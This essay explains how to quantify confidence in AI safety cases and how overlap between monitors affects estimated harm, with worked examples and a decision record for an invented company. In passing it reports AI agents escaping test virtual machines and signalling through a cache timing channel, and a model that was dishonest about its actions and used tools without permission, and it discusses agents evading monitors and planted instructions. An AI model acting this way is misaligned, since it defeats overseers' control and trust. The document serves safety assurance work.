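overall risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − confidence) × (risk if it is wrong)

If all 1,000 harmful actions could get through when the argument is wrong, the company's overall risk is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 136 harms a year. Another company might be certain that its system causes 136 harms a year. Both have the same overall risk, but the first should look for flaws in its argument, while the second needs better checks. A safety case that reported only the figure of 136 would not show which remedy was needed.

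A company can also raise its confidence by making a weaker claim. "At most 100 harms a year" is easier to support than "at most 40", so a confidence figure means little without the exact claim.

### The product and sum-of-doubts rules

In *Assurance 2.0*, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and deal with its defeaters. They then assign a probability to each claim that rests directly on evidence and work upwards to the parent claims. Each parent claim follows from the claims beneath it, together with any side claim.

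The product rule multiplies the confidences:

confidence in the parent = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × ... × *c*ₙ

This assumes that the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule defines doubt as 1 minus confidence, and adds the doubts:

confidence in the parent ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + ... + *d*ₙ)

If the answer is negative, the lower bound is 0. The bound holds however the claims depend on one another. It is one of the Fréchet bounds, applied to claims instead of checks.

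If two independent claims each have 10% doubt, the product rule gives 81% confidence that both are true, while subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 80%. The 1% difference is the chance that both claims are false, which the sum counts twice. The sum is exact only when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues write that it is exact when the doubts are independent, but this is a slip, because independent claims can both be false.

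### A fragment of a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to part of a safety case about AI-enabled cyberattacks. They had expanded the template that Feakins and colleagues criticised for moving straight from evidence to a claim. The parent claim is that the developer will detect any new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. The time limit matters because another branch of the case includes the claim that a new type of attack won't cause more than $1 billion of harm within seven days.

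Three claims support it, with confidences that Barrett and colleagues chose for illustration:

| Claim | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The AI goes offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The side claim linking them is that the three activities follow one another without delay. If this is certain, the product rule gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432, and the sum of doubts gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

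Each piece of evidence also needs its own side claim. For example, a successful shutdown test supports the third claim only if the test resembled real conditions, in which staff under pressure might not follow the emergency procedure. When Barrett and colleagues included doubts about the side claims, the product fell to about 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts bound fell to 0.

They then asked how sure a developer would have to be of each part to reach 95% confidence in the parent claim. The fragment has seven parts: three claims with their evidence, a side claim for each, and the linking claim. If all seven have equal confidence, each needs about 99.3% under either rule (1 − 0.05/7, or the seventh root of 0.95). The rules nearly agree because, when the doubts are small, two parts are rarely wrong at once.

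A full safety case would be much longer. With 100 parts at 99.3% confidence each, the product rule would give about 50% confidence in the whole case, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% would give 30%. Reaching 95% would require about 99.95% confidence in every part, which is hard to imagine for a claim about how staff will behave in an emergency.

Under both rules, adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the total, so a thorough argument can score worse than a careless one with unstated assumptions. The method lets assessors correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

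### Shared staff, budget and information

The three activities in the fragment could share a budget, a team and research findings, and the decision to take the AI offline would depend on information from the monitoring. The product rule assumes there are no such links, while the sum of doubts allows for any dependence without using what the developer knows about it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a budget cut that would weaken all three activities, and that they are otherwise independent. These invented figures keep the original confidences:

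| | No cut (80%) | Cut (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring works | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Revision works | 97.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Shutdown works | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| All three work | 65% | 2% | 52% |

The overall figure of 52% is higher than the product rule's 43% because all three activities have to work, so it is better for their failures to coincide than to be spread over different occasions. With two checks that back each other up, a shared cause would instead make system failure more likely. But the table also shows that the response would almost certainly fail after a budget cut, which can't be seen from a single overall figure.

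Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, instead treat each confidence in the fragment as conditional on the earlier steps having worked, because revision follows detection and shutdown follows revision. Multiplying the confidences then gives an exact result without assuming independence. In the budget example, the conditional confidences are 60%, 95% and about 92%, which multiply to 52%.

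This works only if the assessors answered the conditional question. An assessor who asks how often the shutdown works would say 80%, while one who asks how often it works after successful monitoring and revision would say 92%. A safety case should therefore record which question the assessors answered.

### Two arguments for the same claim

Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the formula according to how the supporting claims relate to the parent. They illustrate the difference with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

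| How the three claims support the parent | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| All are needed, with unknown dependence (sum of doubts) | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent (product) | 0.612 |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns (average) | 0.85 |
| Each supports the whole parent, but the weaker ones add nothing new | 0.9 |
| Each supports the whole parent independently | 0.997 |

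In the last row, a second or third line of argument adds confidence because it can remove concerns the others leave open. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code (code that should never run but that a fault might activate). Testing gives 95% confidence, and analysing the code without running it gives 90%. If the remaining doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

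They multiply this by their confidence in the side claim that the two methods are adequate and independent. If that is 90%, the total drops to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This makes sense if a false side claim would undermine both methods. If it would mean only that the methods overlap, the developer could still rely on testing, and confidence would be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

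A shared assumption can cancel the gain. Suppose the invented company has two arguments for its claim of at most 40 harms a year. One uses its tests, at 95% confidence, and the other uses a review of last year's records, at 90%. Both rely on the same staff definition of a harmful action, and neither argument holds if that definition is wrong:

| Chance that the shared definition is wrong | Combined confidence |
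|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 98.6% |
| 3% | 96.9% |
| 5% | 95% |

In the last row, all the doubt about the tests comes from the definition. Reviewing the records can't reduce that doubt, so the second argument adds nothing. To gain confidence, the company would need evidence about the definition, perhaps from outsiders who classify the same actions without seeing the staff's labels.

When assessors don't know how much two arguments overlap, the possible range for their combined confidence can be wide. Bloomfield and Rushby note that two arguments with 49% confidence each could together give anything from 49% to 98%.

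Barrett and colleagues also describe a way to judge a second piece of evidence before collecting it. It adds most when it would be surprising given only the first piece, but expected if the claim were also true. Suppose the company is 90% confident after its tests, and the records would look good 98% of the time if the claim is true. If they would look good only 30% of the time when the claim is false, a good result raises confidence to about 97%. If the same faulty definition would make them look good 95% of the time even when the claim is false, confidence rises only to 90.3%.

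### The dispute over numerical confidence

Critics think these calculations turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods and found they could produce implausible results. With one method, cutting confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from about 90% to 86%. They also found that the methods' inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical cases.

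Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would reject an argument with such a weak side claim before calculating anything. Their formula would also multiply by the confidence in the side claim, so the resulting confidence would be almost zero.

Another criticism is that splitting a claim can change the average confidence. Two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived. Their formula also allows assessors to weight each claim by its share of the risk, and splitting a claim then wouldn't change the total. But they too support their method with worked examples, so Graydon and Holloway's demand for validation still applies.

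Many practitioners share the critics' doubts. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods, five were unclear or had no opinion, and one was positive. The positive practitioner had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities.

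A developer can instead report how many defeaters it has resolved, such as 8 out of 10. This avoids invented probabilities, but the two unresolved defeaters might be the most serious. Diemert and colleagues note that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds.

Verbal estimates can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a strategic failure. They also acknowledge the danger of relying on numbers. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

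The strongest reason to use the numbers is that they can show which doubts matter most. In the cyber-misuse fragment, halving the doubt about monitoring raises the product from 0.432 to 0.576, while halving the doubt about shutdown raises it to 0.486 and halving the doubt about revision raises it to 0.456. The sum of doubts gives the same order, so the developer should work on monitoring first even if nobody believes the totals. This order still depends on the estimates, and would change if revision were the weakest activity. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend also considering how likely each defeater is to prove correct and how much work it would take to investigate.

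A calculation can also show that the evidence behind a high confidence figure is weak. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby with invented probabilities, a developer requires the specification to be easy to test before testing begins. This requirement raises confidence in software that passes only from 99.49% to 99.85%, but it lowers the chance that incorrect software passes from 33% to 13%.

Barrett and colleagues propose making the initial estimates easier to reproduce by asking a panel of language models to play the experts. These estimates can still be wrong, because language models often share mistakes.

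Bloomfield and Rushby presented their formulas in March 2026 as an additional tool, keeping logical soundness and the search for defeaters as the main tests. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as Herd and Heinemann do for running systems. This distinguishes a claim with strong evidence for and against it from one with hardly any evidence, although someone might give both 50% confidence. In the paper's example, weakening one assumption made confidence in the top claim lower and less certain. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods fit Assurance 2.0 poorly, because reviewers should resolve disbelief before calculating confidence.

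In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues treated confidence as only one part of what a decision-maker must understand. They propose that whoever approves a system should show they can explain the safety case, predict what would happen if something changed, and challenge its reasoning. That person would also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. The team designed tests of these abilities but has not yet tried them on decision-makers.

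## Choosing a default when no threshold has been validated

Deciding whether the hypothetical company can switch on its agent means comparing the estimated number of harms a year with a limit. The company has calculated 10, 18.1, 32.5 and 100 harms a year for the same two checks, using different assumptions about how their misses overlap. Until someone shows which assumption is right, a reviewer uses one as the default. The most defensible default assumes the worst about links that nobody has measured or that an adversary could exploit, and uses a measured upper bound for the rest. But no default can settle the decision until someone says how much harm is acceptable.

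### The risk ceiling

The risk ceiling is the highest frequency or probability of a given harm that the decision-maker will accept. Tests alone can't establish it, because it depends on what people are willing to bear, but evidence can show whether it is sensible. Suppose each harm destroys one database, and the company chooses a ceiling of 50 harms a year because its staff can restore about one database a week. The company could rehearse some restorations, consult the customers whose data is at stake, and check whether losses tend to come one at a time. If 20 databases might disappear in one day, a yearly average is the wrong kind of ceiling.

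Engineers normally set the ceiling before they analyse the risk. Ziosi and colleagues place this step in the planning stage and give the example of a goal that no single failure may cause loss of life. Such a goal limits dependence without setting a number. If the company adopted a similar goal for databases, its out-of-date inventory would violate that goal, because this one fault defeats both checks.

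Developers of the most advanced AI mostly set their own risk limits. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires, but that frontier AI has no such standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as ways to keep risk at an acceptable level, which leaves "acceptable" to be defined. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable risk tiers, justify which risks they accept and include a safety margin, but it doesn't set a common maximum probability of harm.

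OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the "High" and "Critical" levels describe what a model can do. A model that reaches either level needs certain safeguards, but the levels don't specify how often those safeguards may fail.

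A later OpenAI proposal has a similar gap. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Even a perfect measure of capability would not determine how much harm is acceptable.

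### The dependence threshold

A dependence threshold is the degree of overlap above which a reviewer stops multiplying two checks' miss rates and gives credit only for the better check. The company's estimate would therefore jump from 10 harms a year to 100 at the threshold, although the actual number rises gradually as overlap increases.

Correlation is a tempting measure for this purpose. If two checks have miss rates *p* and *q*, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then:

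joint miss rate = *pq* + φ × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Yang planned to treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as close to independence, but rejected that cut-off after a clearly dependent pair passed. The cut-off would also let a reviewer underestimate how often both checks fail. Using the company's numbers, two checks that each miss 10% and have a correlation of 0.3 would allow 37 harms a year, but a reviewer who multiplied the miss rates would report little more than a quarter of that. For two checks that each miss 1%, the true joint miss rate at the same correlation would be about 31 times the product.

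The tolerable correlation also depends on the risk ceiling. The company can tolerate a correlation of about 0.44 with a ceiling of 50 harms a year, but only about 0.06 with a ceiling of 15. To validate a general threshold, researchers would need to measure joint misses for many pairs of checks, including after updates, and show that pairs below the threshold keep harms within the ceiling. There appears to be no such study of AI monitors. A company that has measured its joint miss rate doesn't need this threshold.

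### The alarm threshold

Many monitors score each action for how suspicious it looks, and block or escalate it if the score reaches an alarm threshold. To validate the threshold, the company would run the monitor on harmful and harmless actions from its own agent, record the misses and false alarms at several thresholds, and repeat this after each update. Lowering the threshold might halve the monitor's misses from 100 to 50 a year and quadruple the harmless actions it blocks from 10,000 to 40,000. In the worst case, where the other check misses everything the monitor misses, there would then be 50 harms a year. The number of harmful actions that actually get past both checks might fall by less than half, because those the monitor still misses are probably hard for both checks to catch.

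OpenAI deliberately accepts false alarms at the first stage of a monitoring system it described in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that simple classifiers scan a model's internal activity and send anything suspicious to an AI reviewer. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag, to check for anything they missed.

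If the invented company did this and its monitor missed 100 harmful actions a year, the sample would contain about five of them, with only a 0.6% chance of containing none. If the monitor missed 20, that chance would be 36%. Random sampling can therefore reveal a badly chosen cut-off quickly, but it is slow to find rare misses.

### When the choice of assumption changes the decision

The four results lead to these decisions under four possible ceilings:

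| Ceiling (harms a year) | Independence: 10 | Beta-factor: 18.1 | Eckhardt–Lee: 32.5 | Fréchet ceiling: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 15 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 100 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

With a ceiling of 5, the company fails under all four of these assumptions, so it can stop arguing about which is right and work on better checks. With a ceiling of 100, it passes under all four, though only just. Allowing for error in the measured miss rates raises the worst case to about 120, so a careful reviewer would still ask for more evidence.

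A ceiling of 15 allows almost no dependence. In the beta-factor model, it is exceeded if a shared cause accounts for just over 6% of each check's misses. Only strong dependence would exceed a ceiling of 50, so a fairly small test might be enough to show whether the checks stay below it.

With 30 joint misses in 1,000 test actions, the company's lower and upper 95% limits are about 22 and 40 harms a year. The upper limit is low enough to accept the system under a ceiling of 50. Under a ceiling of 15, the same test is evidence against the system, because even the lower limit is above the ceiling. A failed worst-case calculation would not be evidence against the system.

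Without an agreed ceiling, a reviewer can't tell whether a dispute about dependence matters. The reviewer should ask for the ceiling before seeing the results, since a company that has already calculated 32.5 might choose a ceiling of 35 so that its result passes.

### The case for assuming the worst

When harm is severe or irreversible, wrongly accepting an agent is much worse than wrongly refusing one. A company that wrongly refuses an agent loses some months of useful work and can reconsider, but if it wrongly accepts one, it may lose the only copy of its customers' records. It also can't wait for experience to correct its estimate of β, because the first joint failure might cause that kind of harm.

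Adversaries are another reason, since they look for actions that every check misses. Yang warns companies facing an adaptive attacker not to treat two "equivalent layers" as protection, because an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that no rule matches.

An adversary can also find links that nobody has mapped. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents testing OpenAI's defences found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. Agents also communicated by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. Engineers who had estimated the dependence between supposedly isolated agents from their known connections would have missed this cache channel.

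The third argument is that a safety case places the burden of proof on the developer, who also controls the checks and can test them together. If reviewers assume by default that the checks' failures overlap completely, the developer has a reason to run that test, because the result can strengthen its case. A default of independence would give the developer little reason to run it, since the result could only weaken the case.

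OpenAI follows precautionary defaults in some of its work. Its staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also trains its frontier models without internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be, so outsiders can't tell when the default should end.

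Supporters of probabilistic estimates can reply that "the worst case" depends on a choice of assumptions. The figure of 100 assumes that the better check's miss rate is accurate, and without that assumption the figure is at least 1,000. A burden of proof also means little unless somebody says how much proof is enough. Refusal can do harm. If staff who do the agent's work by hand destroy 60 databases a year, refusing the agent because it might destroy 100 keeps those 60 losses, when the agent might really destroy 32.5. Defenders of the worst case would answer that the 60 comes from records and the 32.5 from a guess about which actions are hard. In this example they would be right until the company had tested its checks.

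### The case for estimating the dependence

A worst-case default can rule out every available system. With a ceiling of 5 harms a year, the company would need a single check that misses no more than 0.5% of harmful actions, however many other checks it had. None of the five checks in Yang's main comparison met that standard, even when referrals to a person counted as catches.

The same default gives a company no reason to add a second equally good check, and it can favour the wrong repair. Suppose the company starts from the Eckhardt–Lee example, where each check misses 55% of the 100 hard actions and 5% of the 900 easy ones. It can afford one improvement to its downstream check:

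| Improvement to the downstream check | Its own misses | Worst case | Estimated harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Misses no easy actions | 55 | 55 | 30.3 |
| Misses 30% of hard actions instead of 55% | 75 | 75 | 18.8 |

Fixing the easy actions ranks first under the worst-case calculation but would prevent about two harms a year, because the monitor already catches most of the easy actions that the downstream check would miss. Fixing the hard actions, which ranks first under the estimate, would prevent about 14.

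Defenders of the worst-case default can accept this and still keep it. A company can use a model to choose repairs and a worst-case limit to decide whether to deploy. It can also count the benefit of a second check if it measures how often both checks miss the same action. The defenders' strongest argument is that the estimate depends on knowing which actions are hard, which a company can learn only by running both checks on the same actions. Doing so gives it a measured joint miss rate, so it no longer needs to choose between an estimate and a worst-case assumption.

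### A rule that combines the two

A mixed rule would work like this:

1. List every link through which the checks could fail together, including any that an adversary could create.
2. Assume the worst for each link that nobody has measured or that an adversary could exploit.
3. For the other links, use the upper limit from a test under operating conditions.
4. If the total is above the ceiling, remove a link, collect more evidence or narrow the claim.
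5. Refuse the use if the total is still too high.

Yang's measurements show why one blanket assumption works badly. Scaled to 1,000 harmful actions a year, two of the pairs would give these results:

| Pair | Multiplying the miss rates | Upper 95% limit from the test | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges (Haiku and Opus) | 11 | About 70 | 105 |
| Fixed rules and one judge (Opus) | 14 | 23 | 105 |

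With a ceiling of 50, both pairs would pass if we assumed their checks fail independently, and neither would pass if we assumed their failures overlap completely. Under the mixed rule, the pair that combines rules with a judge passes and the pair of two judges does not. This gives a company a reason to buy checks that fail on different actions. But the result applies only to actions like those in the test, and the rule would give neither pair credit for separate failures against an attacker who adapts.

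The rule's weakest point is deciding what counts as an adversary. A developer will be reluctant to count its own agent as one, but can't safely exclude it without evidence. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes tried to use outside tools without permission. Those findings make it hard to assume that an agent's mistakes are always innocent, though they don't show that the model planned to defeat its monitors.

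Evidence that an agent doesn't try to evade its checks could justify moving it out of the adversarial category. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes four claims that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will examine during four months at OpenAI: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters most for dependence, because seeing no attempts is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one.

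A company can also misuse a narrower claim. Suppose it claims that the agent reads only documents written by staff. If software enforces that restriction, it removes a path for outside attackers. But if staff routinely paste in emails from customers, the claim doesn't match the system the company runs.

### Claim limits in nuclear and industrial safety

Engineers in older industries have a default between assuming independence and assuming the worst case. They use a claim limit, which is the best reliability that a reviewer will accept for a kind of system, even if the calculated reliability is better. Britain's nuclear regulator says in its Safety Assessment Principles that claims about common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands, and that complex or new systems may need a worse figure. IEC 61508 sets the same lower limit for a single safety system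 that acts on demand. In the process industries, IEC 61511 lets an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

Suppose a reviewer refused to credit any pair of AI monitors with a joint miss rate below 2%, a figure invented for this example. If the company multiplied its monitors' miss rates and reported 10 harms a year, the reviewer would use 20. A company with one check that misses 10% could still get credit for adding a second, down to the 2% limit, which the Fréchet ceiling would not allow. But the nuclear limit is based on decades of experience with relatively simple equipment, while any limit for AI monitors would at present be a judgement based on few failure records. Without those records, the mixed rule is safer because it requires a test of the actual pair.

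British law also requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below a ceiling. They must take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the tolerable limit for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It first published such figures after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. AI developers have nothing similar to build on, although the way a society validates a ceiling is closer to a public inquiry than to any laboratory test.

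A company needs a probabilistic estimate to meet its duty to reduce risk further. Suppose a third check costs the company $50,000 a year and each harm costs $10,000. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the check lowers the expected harms from 32.5 to 16.8, which saves about $157,000, so the company should buy it. The Fréchet ceiling is 100 harms with or without the check, so it doesn't show this benefit. A company therefore has good reason to calculate both figures and use the worst case only to decide whether the system is acceptable at all.

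### What OpenAI asks of combined safeguards

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation is hard.

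The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of safeguard in OpenAI's guidelines: alignment training to make the model less likely to misbehave, containment to keep it inside a closed environment, and live monitoring to catch what it does wrong. The guidelines cover only training, not later use of the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

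Some of the measures are sound engineering and break particular dependencies that a list of separate safeguards would miss. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because alignment training on their grades could then teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitor that reads the same reasoning. Storing records of the agent's activity where nobody can alter them prevents a misbehaving agent from destroying evidence that investigators need.

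They don't by themselves show how often alignment, containment and monitoring would all fail together. Neither The Indian Express' account nor Zvi's outline of the guidelines mentions an assumption about that frequency or a limit on the combined risk. The outline includes worst-case stress tests, written dissents and a requirement to account for the remaining risk. Zvi calls it a good aspirational list, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

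OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard" and a review at each stage of whether the combined protections are sufficient. "Dependence" here means how heavily OpenAI relies on one layer. A system that relies equally on four layers can still lose all four to one cause. OpenAI says it depends more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, so a reviewer would want to know how often a model that escapes containment also evades its monitor. A training safety case could report how many test escapes the monitor detected.

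### A decision record for the invented company

The company wants to give its agent access to all its systems for a year. Before anyone saw the test results, the head of operations set a ceiling of 50 destroyed databases a year, based on how many the staff can restore. The reviewer then applied the mixed rule to each link:

| Link | Evidence | Treatment | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks misjudge the same action | 30 joint misses in 1,000 test actions, with the checks connected | Upper 95% limit | 40 |
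| The software that feeds both checks stalls | One outage in 200 days | Upper 95% limit, with a test every hour | 0.5 |
| An outsider plants instructions in a document | None | Worst case | 1,000 or more |
| The agent tries to evade both checks | None | Worst case | 1,000 or more |

The first two links add up to about 41 harms a year. Adding the doubts gives at least 90% confidence in that total, if the test actions represent real use. With a daily test instead of an hourly one, the upper limit for outages alone would be about 12 harms a year, and the total would be above 50.

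The company can remove the path for planted instructions by blocking all documents from outside. It can't remove the possibility that the agent evades its checks in the same way, and it has no evidence that would limit the damage. The reviewer therefore refuses access to all systems and approves a smaller use:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may work on 45 internal databases for 12 months. |
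| Claim | No more than 45 databases will be lost in the year, even if both checks fail every time. |
| Dependence assumption | None is needed, because the agent can't reach more databases than the ceiling allows. |
| Conditions | The agent and the databases run on separate machines with no network connection to other systems. The databases hold no customer data. Staff keep tested backups out of the agent's reach and don't give it replacements for lost databases during the year. |
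| Open doubt | Someone might connect the machines to another system for convenience. Staff inspect the connections every week. |
| Dissent | The head of engineering would accept the estimate of 41, because a year of logs shows no sign of evasion. |
| Reasons to stop | Any network connection, any attempt to evade a check, or a change to the agent that nobody has reviewed. |

The dissent is reasonable, and a reviewer who trusted the logs could approve full access while blocking outside documents. But an agent that evaded both checks might leave no sign in those logs. To change the decision, the company would have to let skilled testers study both checks and spend time trying to get harmful actions past them. It would also need evidence about whether the agent tries to evade checks when it has the opportunity and would benefit. Even 299 failed attacks in a row wouldn't prove that fewer than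 1% of a real adversary's attacks would get past both checks, because the testers' attempts aren't a random sample of what that adversary would try.
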